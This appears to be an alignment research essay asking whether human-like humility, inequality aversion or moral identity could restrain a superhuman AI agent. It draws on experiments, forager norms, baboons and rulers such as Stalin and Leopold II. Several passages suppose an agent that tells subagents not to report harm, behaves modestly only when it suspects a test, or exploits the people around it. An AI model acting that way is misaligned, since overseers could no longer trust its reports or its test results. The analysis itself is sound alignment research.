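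The Hadza experiment removed the pressure from neighbours that Stibbard-Hawkes describes in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), and about 59% of those who started with more food gave nothing. Much of the restraint on having more food than others therefore seems to be external. People may not expect banana chips to be shared the way meat is, so the result could make the Hadza look less generous than they are. But the researchers could still see each choice, so some people may have shared to make a good impression.

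The result doesn't mean that foragers are unusually selfish. Smith says foragers in earlier games gave away about 10% of what they had, compared with 40% to 50% for American students, but Stibbard-Hawkes insists that the Hadza are no more or less generous than other people.

### Choosing not to know

Some people who seem to care about fairness avoid finding out whether they are being unfair. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment in which players could either get $6 and leave another person with $1, or have both of them get $5. About three-quarters chose the equal result.

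In another version, players still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but did not know which choice was better for the other person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the hidden amounts were the same as in the first version, only a little over a third chose $5 each.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't easily explain this. A player with a *β* above 0.2 prefers $5 each to $6 for himself and $1 for the other player, so he should always click, because the free information helps him avoid the result he dislikes. Many players apparently cared more about feeling fair than about how the money was split.

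Later experiments support the finding. In a 2023 meta-analysis covering more than 6,500 participants, Linh Vu and colleagues found that 40% avoided information about how their choices affected others. When participants could remain ignorant, they made generous choices about 16 percentage points less often.

A superhuman agent would be very good at working out how its success affected people, but it could choose not to. A chief executive who feels bad about firing people can tell her deputies not to report how many they fired. Similarly, an agent that delegated work to other programs could tell them not to report how the work affected people.

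### Money, food and rank

Most of these experiments used money or food, and people may not feel the same about rank. Even among goods, the type may matter. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* (2017) reports that Poles and the Tsimane shared all three in similar ways, but *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality* (2022) reports that whether adults rejected unequal allocations depended on the type of reward.

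Rank differs from food in two ways that might weaken the discomfort of having more than others. A chess champion can't share first place the way a hunter can share an antelope. The player in second place may also have everything she needs, so if people dislike being ahead partly because they feel sorry for those with less, they should mind having high rank less than having more food than a hungry neighbour.

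In experiments, Anderson and Hildreth gave students false status ratings. Students with the only high rating in their group felt no worse than students in groups of equals, even though they had not earned it. This suggests that *β*, the weight people put on discomfort at having more than others, is on average close to zero or negative for status. However, the students had not chosen their ratings, and they might have felt differently if they had put themselves first.

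Competition also makes people more comfortable with being ahead. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided having more than friends or neighbours but tolerated it more with competitors or salesmen. Colleagues can become competitors when they compete for rank, and may then feel less discomfort at having more than each other.

One selfish player can make fair-minded people act selfishly. In the public goods game, four players choose how much to put into a common fund, and each dollar in the fund pays 50 cents to every player. Someone who dislikes inequality may contribute if the others do, but not if he expects to end up behind. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, contributions collapse if even one of the four has a *β* (discomfort at having more than others) below 0.5. They assume 40% of people are above that level, so the chance that four random players all are is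 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. In the final round of the experiments they reviewed, 73% of players contributed nothing.

People who dislike being ahead may therefore be more common than ruthless competition suggests. A lone superhuman agent would have no rivals pressuring it to compete, so its own dislike of being ahead (*β*) would matter much more.

People compare themselves only with some others. Fehr and Schmidt mention research finding that workers in firms without unions compared their pay only with that of others in the same firm. A surgeon may feel awkward about earning more than an equally skilled colleague but never think about the hospital's cleaners. An artificial agent might compare itself only with other artificial agents and feel no discomfort about having far more than humans.

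### Advantages that seem earned

Advantages in laboratory experiments usually come from luck. Fehr and Schmidt point out that participants arrive as equals and researchers assign their roles at random, so an equal split is the natural standard. Outside the laboratory, people often think they deserve to be ahead. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* (2022) describes adults as averse to inequality when people have similar needs or have made similar efforts. *The immorality of too much money* (2025) mentions the criticism that experiments on inequality ignore the effort people put into becoming rich.

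The formula can include this. Let *d* be the lead that a person thinks he deserves. His discomfort becomes

*β max(x − y − d, 0)*.

If he is ahead by 8 and thinks he deserves to be, he feels no discomfort, however large his *β* is.

People who are already ahead may set *d* generously. *Egalitarian norms can deflate identity-bias link in real-life groups* (2025) cites research in which members of high-status groups were more likely to see unequal outcomes as fair if they thought their group was entitled to more. *From principles to practice* (2025) reports a survey in which people with higher incomes or a higher class position divided pay more unequally among three imaginary employees. They may have come to see inequality as fair because they succeeded, or people who already thought so may have been more likely to succeed.

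A superhuman agent would win by ability, so it could see every victory as earned. If it produced a thousand times as much as a human expert and thought rewards should match contributions, it could have a thousand times as much without discomfort. As it became more capable, *d* would increase, so the agent would feel less discomfort as others became less able to restrain it.

The agent might instead see its ability as luck, because it did nothing to deserve its design. A gifted singer could think the same about her voice, although many gifted people take pride in their talent. Programmers could try to remove *d* from the formula. The agent would then feel uncomfortable about any advantage, even one that people had good reason to give it, such as the final say over medical diagnoses when it diagnoses better than any doctor.

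### What the discomfort could make an agent do

For groups, Fehr and Schmidt average the gap between a person and each of the others. Suppose that an agent is ahead of everyone, and that giving up one unit of what it has would make every other person better off by *k*. The average gap would shrink by 1 + *k*, so the sacrifice is worthwhile to the agent if

*β > 1/(1 + k)*.

| What the agent does with one unit | Gain to each other person, *k* | *β* must be above |
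|---|---|---|
| Gives it up without helping anyone | 0 | 1 |
| Divides it among 1,000 people | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Gives it to the only other person | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses it to make a medicine worth 9 to everyone | 9 | 0.1 |

Even mild discomfort could make an agent generous when it could help many people by giving up little. But only extreme discomfort would make it give up an advantage when doing so helped nobody, or spread only a small benefit among many people. People would probably also admire the agent more for sharing its wealth, which could widen its lead in status.

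Copying human feelings about inequality could also be dangerous, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. With an *α* of 4, someone who is behind will give up a dollar to make the person ahead lose $1.25. If two superhuman agents had this feeling, the lower-ranked one would have a reason to attack the other even at a loss to itself. Programmers would want to copy the aversion to being ahead (*β*) without the aversion to being behind (*α*), which might be possible if Gao and colleagues are right that the two work separately.

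Discomfort at being ahead looks like a weak bound on status competition. It passes the first test in some people, who share even when the recipient can't know who they are, and it doesn't depend on effort or age. But there is little sign that it applies to rank, and people can avoid it by not looking or by deciding that they deserve their position. It also may not last without correction, because an agent that nobody could challenge would hear less and less often that its advantages were undeserved.

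## Norms of humility and what keeps them in force

Some societies repeatedly remind successful people that they deserve no special treatment. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, whom older books call the !Kung, do it by insulting the meat they provide. *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee 1969) describes how the anthropologist Richard Lee bought the largest ox he could find to thank the people he was studying. He estimated that it would give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat. For days, visitors told him it was a bag of bones, and an old man known for his fierceness warned that people would fight over so little food. On Christmas morning, the first cuts went through about two inches of fat. The man with the knife still insisted that the animal was a wreck, and everyone rolled on the ground laughing.

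Hunters get the same treatment. A man who has killed something big sits down in silence until somebody asks what he saw. He replies that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or perhaps just a tiny animal. The people who go to fetch the meat complain about the long walk, and the hunter agrees that they should leave most of it for the hyenas. Tomazo, a fine hunter, explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, so they insult his meat to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

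A good hunter keeps his prestige under this custom, because anyone who hears "just a tiny one" knows that the animal is large. But he can't easily use that prestige to give orders while everyone is laughing at him. Lee decided that he had been an obvious target, since he controlled the only tobacco in a thousand square miles and had sometimes cut off people who didn't cooperate.

If hunters belittle their kills only to avoid worse mockery, the custom is a mild form of leveling, and so an external bound. It would be an internal bound if boasting felt wrong to them even when they expected no punishment.

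### How children learn it

Most research on how forager children learn norms concerns sharing rather than modesty. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of it. San parents encourage eight-month-old babies who hand objects to other people. In Central Africa, Aka adults may insult or hit a child who refuses to share, or withhold food. BaYaka children in the Republic of the Congo divide food into tiny portions during play and send them to other children, as adults do with real meals.

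BaYaka adults seldom single out an offender. They condemn selfishness in public speeches, satirize it in performances, or blame a failed hunt on bad sharing. In interviews, they mostly said they had learned to share by watching and imitating others. But *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo*, a study based on observing children, found that adults passed on social norms mainly by teaching, while children picked up skills such as foraging by imitation and practice. Perhaps people forget being corrected, or don't think of a comic performance as a lesson.

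Prestige probably helps too, since the admired hunters whom young Ju/'hoansi want to learn from talk down their own kills. A boy who copies how they hunt is likely to copy how they talk about it, and people laugh at him when he forgets. Eventually he may feel ashamed of a boast before anyone comments on it, and proud of keeping quiet. In *The genetic side of gene-culture coevolution*, Gintis (2004) calls such feelings internal sanctions.

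People can know a norm without wanting to follow it. Lew-Levy and colleagues describe an experiment in which German children aged 6 to 9 shared more when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wanted.

*How we learn social norms* suggests that people may internalize a norm as a personal value, as what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* adds that people internalize their membership of a group as well as its rules. A hunter who thinks boasting is wrong might stay modest anywhere, while one who is modest because that is how Ju/'hoansi behave might change among people who behave differently.

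### Why internalization might evolve

A person who obeys a norm when nobody is looking gives up things that others take. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, used computer simulations to study how such a tendency could have evolved. Their model concerns joint work, such as hunting or defending the group, and the norm's content comes from outside the model. Its main assumptions are these:

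- Each member of a group decides whether to contribute to the joint work and whether to punish those who don't. Both are costly.
- Members care about their material payoff and, to a degree that they inherit, about following the norm.
- At first, the norm means almost nothing to anybody.
- Individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and more productive groups are more likely to survive and multiply.

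Let *π* be a person's material payoff. Let *x* be 1 if she contributes and 0 if she doesn't, and let *y* be 1 if she punishes and 0 if she doesn't. The norm values contributing at *a* and punishing at *b*. She chooses whatever makes this largest:

*(1 − η)π + η(ax + by)*

The inherited trait *η* runs from 0, for someone who cares only about payoffs, to 1, for someone who cares only about the norm.

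To see how punishment changes the outcome, suppose joining a hunt leaves a person 3 worse off than staying at home, the norm gives joining a value of 5, and each punisher imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who stays at home.

| Other members who punish | What she loses by joining | She joins if *η* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −1 | any value |

Now suppose that punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by 1 and that the norm also assigns punishing a value of 5. Anyone with an *η* above 0.17 will punish. Two people with an *η* of 0.2 are enough to make a group of 16 join the hunt, even if the other 14 care nothing for the norm. If the norm assigned no value to punishing, those two would stay at home like everyone else.

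The simulations gave similar results. Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting only contributions was not effective. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of *a* and *b*. Where internalization evolved, its average strength was between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80% of people contributed. But when the norm's value was 1 for contributing and only 0.5 for punishing, about 3% contributed. People who internalized such a norm probably contributed while others did not, and so left fewer descendants.

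In the example, an observer would see 16 people following the norm, although 14 of them are only avoiding fines. Even the two who are committed to it would break it for a large enough gain. At an *η* of 0.3, which is typical of the successful groups in the simulation, a person would break a norm worth 5 for any material gain above about 2.1. Someone who could gain a great deal by breaking the norm would need to have internalized it far more deeply than most people to keep following it.

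The model can't show whether humility outlasts enforcement, because *η* never changes during a person's life.

### Giving in private

In 2004, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner gave people in three Ju/'hoan villages $10 each and let them share it with an unnamed person from the same village. Only she would know who had given what. According to the website Peaceful Societies, players insisted on a minimum gift of $1, since otherwise it wouldn't be a game of giving, but they gave little more than that. They gave even less when they then played the ultimatum game, where people usually give more because the recipient can refuse the offer. Some who had offered $4 or $5 in the first game gave less once they realised that nobody would find out. Recipients didn't punish low offers, according to Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours*.

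The same people then took the money to town and bought food. In one village, they shared the cooked meals equally, although they had not all paid the same amount. They left out a faction that had failed to share a goat properly, and criticised its members loudly enough for them to hear. The two sides fought the next day, and the excluded group moved away.

Sharing among the Ju/'hoansi therefore seems to depend heavily on people knowing who gave what. The private Hadza experiment with banana chips supports the same conclusion.

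However, secrecy hides who the recipient is as well as removing the threat of punishment. Ju/'hoan customs cover what a person owes his sister or a hungry neighbour, but they may not cover how much of an anthropologist's money he should give an unnamed stranger. The players were also short of food because their welfare payments were late.

These games are also weak evidence about humility. Wiessner had wondered whether anyone would give away more than $5 to look important. Nobody did, but the gifts were anonymous, so a large one would have impressed hardly anyone. A more direct test would be to ask hunters in private how much better they think they are than their neighbours and whether they deserve more say.

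### New neighbours and new money

If people have internalized humility, they should stay humble when they move somewhere that rewards boasting, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Lew-Levy and colleagues mention Matsigenka children in Peru who adopted the norms of their Mestizo neighbours, mainly through contact at school. In their own experiment in the Congo, BaYaka foragers and their farming neighbours, the Bandongo, had learned by middle childhood how to share both within their own group and with the other. People can evidently follow different norms with different groups, so someone who is modest at home may not be modest elsewhere.

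A newcomer can also learn to sound humble without feeling it. Shortly before the feast, Lee announced that he was poor and blind, and that people would have to make do with his thin old ox. He had learned the local way of talking, but he had also lost his temper several times and privately decided to serve the ox whatever anyone thought.

There is better evidence on what happens when a group's own circumstances change. *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks* (Wiessner and Huang, 2022) compares what Ju/'hoansi owned in 1974, when most lived by foraging, and in 2018, when they lived in settled villages and needed cash or government aid. In 1974, the average person exchanged gifts with 15 partners, some up to 200 km away. By 2018, few people knew this system except from stories, and the share of gifts involving distant relatives or unrelated people had fallen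 from 23% to 1%.

People also found ways to avoid sharing money. Of 188 people whose spending the researchers recorded after a payday, 67 had shared nothing. People with government salaries shared 7% of their income, while those who gathered and sold devil's claw, a medicinal plant that groups of families harvest together, shared 25%. Many people with steady incomes had bought goods on credit, and their debts gave them a reason to refuse requests. Wiessner told the University of Utah that the norm itself had changed, so that people who once had to share most of what they had can now meet their own needs first and share what is left.

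People who earn wages may also need each other less. *Reciprocal exchanges across multilayered networks show an emerging patron–client system* explains that wages let them store wealth for hard times, so they depend much less on sharing.

Political equality lasted better. Wiessner and Huang found that people with modern houses still drank tea with neighbours in traditional huts, and spent little on showing off beyond a good set of clothes and a basic phone. Ju/'hoansi did not employ each other as household servants. Over two decades, seven managers of the local conservancy, which looks after the area's land and wildlife, lost a vote or quit after often questionable accusations. Thomson and colleagues report central leadership among settled !Kung, which is compatible with this turnover if leaders now exist but struggle to keep their positions.

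This looks like evidence that humility survives without foraging, though it is still enforced, because ambitious people have reason to fear being removed as managers. As Boehm argued, people who hate being ruled may still want power over others.

The anthropologist Thomas Widlok holds that equality in such societies depends largely on each generation keeping up leveling practices. Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, considers this alongside the question of whether people in egalitarian societies share certain values or are compelled towards them because they are all vulnerable to each other. People shared less once they could earn, store and hide wealth, which suggests that vulnerability matters a good deal.

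### The baboons of Forest Troop

A group can also stay gentle without punishing anybody. Sapolsky and Share (2004), in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, describe a troop of olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve. In the early 1980s, some of its males ate every morning from a rubbish pit at a tourist lodge. They had to compete with another troop for the food, so the males who went were unusually aggressive. Infected meat in the pit then caused a tuberculosis outbreak that killed all the males who ate there (46% of the troop's adult males) and no other member of the troop.

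Forest Troop was much calmer by 1986, which isn't surprising, since only the less aggressive males had survived. But male baboons leave the troop they were born in at adolescence and join another. By 1993, every adult male in the troop had arrived since 1986, and the troop was still calm. Sapolsky and Share compared the troop in 1993–96 with its earlier records and with a troop about 50 km away.

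Forest Troop's males attacked females less often and spent more time grooming with them. In the comparison troops, about 80% of dominance encounters (in which one male gives way to another) were between males more than two ranks apart. Such encounters usually mean that a strong male is harassing a much weaker one, and Forest Troop had far fewer of them. Its low-ranking males did not have the raised stress hormones that low-ranking males had shown before the outbreak.

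Males in Forest Troop still competed for rank, though. They had as many dominance encounters as males elsewhere, and their overall aggression was similar. As elsewhere, the top male kept his position for about a year, and high rank gave roughly the same mating advantage. The males therefore showed restraint in how they treated the weak, but there is no sign that they wanted high rank any less.

To find out how newcomers picked up the style, Sapolsky and Share looked at five males who had joined Forest Troop and twelve who had joined the comparison troops. On arrival, the newcomers pushed females away from food and resting places equally often in all the troops, so Forest Troop didn't seem to attract gentler males. Its resident males treated newcomers the same way resident males elsewhere did, but its females groomed newcomers much sooner and sat closer to them. The females were friendly whether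 or not a newcomer had just behaved well, which suggests they weren't training him with rewards. Either the newcomers copied the resident males, or they relaxed because the females around them were relaxed.

A high ratio of females to males wasn't enough to explain the style, since other troops with at least two females for every male behaved more like the comparison troops.

The calm style persisted in the group while individual males came and went. It is harder to say whether the males themselves changed in a lasting way. The best test would be to follow a Forest Troop male into an ordinary troop and see whether he stayed gentle. Sapolsky and Share raise this question but have no data on it. They do cite an experiment in which researchers moved female baboons into groups of another species with a different social structure, and the females adopted the local behavior within hours. If males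 adjust as easily, a Forest Troop male might soon become aggressive again in an ordinary troop.

Sapolsky and Share also think the culture would be vulnerable to a male who took advantage of it, or to many newcomers arriving at once. So although the troop did not seem to correct its males, their restraint may have depended on the baboons around them. A superhuman agent surrounded by friendly people might be gentle for similar reasons, but nobody could stop it if it exploited them. The study covers a single troop with ten adult males, so it shows that such a culture can last for a decade but not how often that happens.

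### Sincere and tactical humility

A person has sincere humility if he believes that his success gives him no claim to rule or look down on others, and acts on this belief even when modesty gains him nothing. A sincerely humble hunter may still know that he is the best shot in camp. Tactical humility is modesty that a person uses to win prestige or avoid attack.

Sincere and insincere hunters both say "just a tiny one" at the fire, so the words show only that they know the custom. People want to know who is sincere, because a sincere partner is safer. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that when cooperation depends on sharing, it is rational to prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. But motives are hard to see, so a signal of good motives is reliable only if it requires a sacrifice. Giving up a position when nobody has demanded it is stronger evidence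 than modest words, which require little sacrifice, though even that can be a tactic if it wins enough admiration.

Tactical and sincere humility are easiest to tell apart when they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a surgeon gets credit for a colleague's idea and is sure nobody will find out. If her humility is tactical, she has no reason to correct the mistake. Or suppose she moves to a hospital where people take modesty for incompetence. A tactically humble surgeon would start boasting, while a sincerely humble one might describe her results more plainly but still wouldn't demand deference.

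An example shows why this matters. Suppose that 20% of modest-seeming surgeons are sincere. The table gives invented chances that sincere and insincere surgeons behave modestly, and the resulting probability that a surgeon who behaves modestly is sincere.

| Situation | Sincere | Tactical | Probability that she is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a prize in public | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Correcting undeserved credit, believing nobody will know | 80% | 10% | 67% |
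| The same, suspecting a test | 80% | 90% | 18% |

An observer learns almost nothing from the public speech but a lot from the secret test, provided the surgeon doesn't suspect it. A superhuman agent would be very good at recognising tests, so its modest behaviour would be poor evidence of its motives as long as it had anything to gain from looking modest.

### What lasts without correction

People who are humble for tactical reasons stop when modesty no longer benefits them. Humble manners also depend on company, since people can learn them quickly and use them only on some occasions. Generosity lasts a little better because some people give in private, but the Ju/'hoansi gave less when nobody knew and shared less when they could avoid it. The conviction that success gives a person no right to rule others is most likely to last, though even this may change if nobody ever challenges it.

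*Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) models how personal norms could change. According to *Modelling social norms*, a person's own standard in the model moves towards what he does, because acting against it is uncomfortable, and towards what he sees others do. An outside authority can also influence the standard.

Here is a simplified version without the authority. Let *z* be the amount of deference that a man thinks he may fairly claim, and suppose that he always claims *t* more than that because it pays. Let *X* be the amount that his friends claim. Each year, his standard changes by

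*rt + k(X − z)*,

where *r* is the pull of his own conduct and *k* is the pull of his friends' example. It stops changing when

*z = X + rt/k*.

If *t* is 1, *r* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.2, his standard settles 0.5 above what his friends claim. If no friend's example affects him, *k* is zero and his standard rises by 0.1 every year without end. He never decides to abandon his humility, and in any single year he claims only slightly more than he thinks is fair.

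The same process can work in the other direction. A man who acts more modestly than he thinks necessary, perhaps to avoid mockery, has a negative *t*, and his standard gradually becomes more modest too. In this way, tactical humility may become sincere, as long as the pressure lasts. But if the pressure stops and claiming more begins to benefit him, his standard can rise again.

Humility therefore passes the third test only in someone who never goes beyond his own standard, so that *t* stays at zero. The simulations by Gavrilets and Richerson sometimes produced a few "oversocialized" individuals, who would make extreme sacrifices for their group regardless of material loss. They might stay humble for life even if nobody corrected them, but they would be just as devoted to a norm of conquest if they had learned that instead.

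## People who held power without effective checks

A few people have ruled for years with hardly anyone able to correct them. They are the closest human equivalent to an agent that nobody can stop, because most of what restrained them had to come from their bodies or their own motives. If internal bounds are strong, many of these rulers should have behaved well even without outside checks.

### A survey of despots

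The anthropologist Laura Betzig compared the rulers of just over a hundred self-governing societies in her 1986 book *Despotism and Differential Reproduction*. She drew the societies from Murdock and White's *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, which lists 186 well-described cultures chosen to represent the world's peoples, each tied to a particular community and date.

For each society, she judged how far the person at the top could get his way in conflicts with others. *Despotic Bias in Conflict Resolution*, an entry in the online cultures database D-PLACE, describes her code as measuring whether he could exploit "his position of strength" to bias the result in his favour. In the most despotic societies, a ruler could have people killed over a trivial insult or for no reason.

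Betzig then found that the most powerful men had more wives and concubines in more despotic societies, and that some kings kept hundreds or even thousands of women. Among the Inca, a chronicler recorded limits that rose with rank: three women for a chief of five men, eight for a governor of a hundred, and fifty for the greatest lords. The emperor had no limit, but everyone below him had a superior who could enforce theirs.

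This is good evidence that despots often used their power for themselves, but weaker evidence about how many people would do so. A king who could have killed his critics but never did would leave few stories of abuse, so a researcher coding his society might reasonably conclude that he lacked the power. The survey could therefore have missed the rulers whose internal bounds held. Neighbouring societies also copy each other, so a hundred societies provide fewer than a hundred independent tests.

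The code also leaves out a ruler's power over slaves and members of his own household, who often had the least protection from him.

### Stalin and his colleagues

Joseph Stalin treated his rivals more violently as they lost the ability to resist him. In the early 1920s he was one of several leaders of the Soviet Communist Party, and Lenin suggested in a letter that the party remove him as general secretary. Stalin kept the post and outmanoeuvred the other leaders. At first, his defeated rivals mostly lost their jobs. In 1929 he expelled Leon Trotsky from the country and removed Nikolai Bukharin from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, but he did not have either man killed at the time.

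In 1932, an official named Martemyan Ryutin circulated a long attack on Stalin that called for his removal. Ryutin was sentenced to ten years in prison. According to a popular story, Stalin wanted him shot and the Politburo refused, although no surviving document confirms this. By 1937 nobody could refuse Stalin, and he had Ryutin shot that year and Bukharin in 1938. The party had elected 139 full and candidate members to its Central Committee in 1934, and Nikita Khrushchev later told a party congress that 98 of them had been arrested and shot. The secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938.

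Stalin had already ruled harshly, and millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933 after his government seized grain from the countryside. The biggest change was in how he treated colleagues, who had once been able to vote him out. This suggests that his earlier restraint towards them had come largely from their power to remove him.

We can't tell from his career whether power changed him or only let him do what he had always been willing to do. The difference matters for testing an agent before giving it power, because a good enough test might find motives the agent already has, but it can't find motives that form only after the agent gains power.

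### Rulers who stopped

Diocletian became Roman emperor in 284 and made visitors kneel and kiss the hem of his robe. In 305 he became the first emperor to retire voluntarily, and moved to a palace on the Adriatic coast. Three years later, former colleagues asked him to take power again. A later Roman writer reports that he refused, praising the cabbages he had planted there himself.

But Diocletian had been so ill in the winter before he retired that people in his capital thought he was dead. He also shared the empire with three other rulers, each with an army, and a hostile contemporary claimed that one of them, Galerius, had threatened him with war unless he left. So a bodily limit and an external bound may both have led him to retire. His refusal to return is better evidence of an internal bound, perhaps satiation, although by then returning would have meant joining a civil war in his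 sixties.

George Washington gave up power twice, first as commander of the American army in 1783 and then as president in 1797. When an officer suggested in 1782 that he become king, he angrily rejected the idea. His conduct looks like sincere humility, though a man with a strong status drive could have made the same choices. He would have had trouble ruling by force, because by the time he resigned his commission, most of his soldiers had gone home, and the thirteen states had just fought a long war to get rid of a king. Resigning also brought him enormous prestige. George III reportedly said that if Washington went back to his farm, he would be the greatest man in the world.

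Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people go off the rails when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew had plenty of power as prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990 "yet stayed pretty sane and humble", but concedes that this power was not absolute.

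Lee Kuan Yew did show some personal restraint. He lived in the same old house for most of his life, wanted it demolished after his death, and discouraged monuments to himself. He handed over the premiership while he was still healthy. But he stayed in the cabinet for another 21 years, and told Singaporeans in 1988 that if he felt something going wrong, he would get up even as they lowered him into his grave. His government held opponents without trial, one of them for more than two decades. After the Privy Council, a court in London, ruled in 1988 that an opposition politician had suffered a grievous injustice, Singapore restricted appeals to it.

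Lee also faced more external bounds than a despot does. He had to win elections, though his party had great advantages in them. Singapore was a tiny country with larger neighbours, and it depended on trade and foreign investment, which a reckless ruler could have driven away. His example shows that a person can hold great power for decades without becoming a Stalin, but it doesn't show that he would have behaved as well without those bounds.

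### The same person with and without checks

It is better to compare how one ruler treated two groups, only one of which could resist him, than to compare different rulers. Rulers differ in character as well as circumstances, so comparing them mixes up the effects of the two.

George Washington, for example, had almost complete legal power over the enslaved people on his estate, who numbered more than 300 when he died in 1799. As president he lived in Pennsylvania, where enslaved people could claim their freedom after six months' residence, so he sent the people he held there out of the state before six months had passed. When a young woman named Ona Judge escaped in 1796, he tried for years to recover her. In his will he ordered that the people he owned himself be freed, but only after his wife's death.

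Leopold II of Belgium is a more extreme case. At home he was a constitutional monarch whose ministers had to countersign his official acts. Parliament controlled the budget, and most working men gained the vote during his reign. From 1885 he also ruled the Congo Free State as a personal possession, by decree and without a parliament. His agents took women hostage to make their husbands collect rubber, and soldiers cut off people's hands. Nobody counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the deaths vary widely, but many historians put them in the millions. Leopold gave up the territory to Belgium in 1908, after an international campaign against him.

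Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo with the same ambition and conscience, so his character can't explain why he ruled them differently. The weaker checks on his power in the Congo can, but other explanations are possible. He never visited the Congo, and many Europeans of his time gave little weight to the welfare of Africans. A similar explanation could apply to Washington's treatment of the people he enslaved. Both men's internal bounds may have covered only some people, which would be just as serious a problem in an agent that didn't count humans as its equals.

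### Giving power to students

Experiments can separate the effects of power from those of character by choosing leaders at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments, which used real money and business students in Switzerland. In the first, the researchers made 162 of the 478 participants leaders. Each leader decided alone how to pay either one or three followers, who stayed anonymous but sat in the same room.

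By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could keep this split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 while followers lost 180. With three followers, the same total loss was split among them. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that raised the leader's own points but lowered the group's total.

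| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before the game, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the harmful option, and the researchers announced the result. They then appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage and the more lucrative fourth option in the third.

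The next table covers the later two stages, and only leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option themselves.

| | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|
| Never took a harmful option | 47% | 19% |
| Took one less than half the time | 80% | 48% |

The second row includes the leaders in the first. More than half of the leaders with little power also broke the rule at least once, although they had nothing to fear from their followers. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but they weren't immune to the effect of gaining power. That effect was about twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low.

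Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a model of discomfort. In simplified form, a leader who takes *x* points, when other people accept *n*, values the result at

*U = x − θ max(x − n, 0)*.

Each point beyond *n* is worth 1 − *θ* to him, so he breaks the norm only if *θ* is below 1. The researchers assume that power reduces *θ*, because powerful people notice less of what they do to others.

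However, these results could occur even if leaders' discomfort stayed the same. If breaking the rule at all feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points, he will refuse to break it for 50 points but agree to for 150. This fits the second experiment fairly well. The estimated chance that a high-power leader chose a harmful option in all five rounds rose only from 20% to 25% when he gained followers, but reached 39% when he gained the lucrative option. Among low-power leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

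That explanation can't account for the effect of extra followers in the first experiment, since they didn't increase what the leader could take. But they did spread the loss, from 60 points for a lone follower to 20 for each of three, and the researchers acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were hurting each person less. A superhuman agent could face both a vast prize and a loss spread over billions of people.

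In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied the same two kinds of power and partly confirmed the result. Leaders with more discretion acted more selfishly. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, but the evidence that this made them more selfish was only suggestive. Mead et al. (2018) followed up on the hormone result and found that power increased entitlement and exploitativeness in people with high testosterone.

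### Whether morality protects the powerful

Other research suggests that power makes some people behave better. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) measured "moral identity", or how central traits such as fairness and caring are to a person's sense of self. They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students. Some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if people took too much.

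After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. The survey showed a similar split. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and people with a weak one less alert. This supports the view in Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* that power frees people to act on motives they already have.

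The two results are hard to compare. Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty, which may be less important here than moral identity. They also gave people real power, whereas DeCelles and colleagues had students remember having it, and describing a time in charge may give people cues about what the researchers expect. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a set of reading notes on this research, warns that much of it relies on such cues and on small shifts in power among students. It also advises readers to check for papers involving Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented data for dozens of studies.

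The kind of power may also matter. *Power corrupts, but control doesn’t* distinguishes power over others from control over one's own life. In a survey of 445 people, those with more power over others were more exploitative, while those with more control over their own lives were less so. A study of 557 employees found that the two had different effects on people in high positions. Although this research is correlational, it offers a reason to give an artificial agent freedom in its own work but not command over people.

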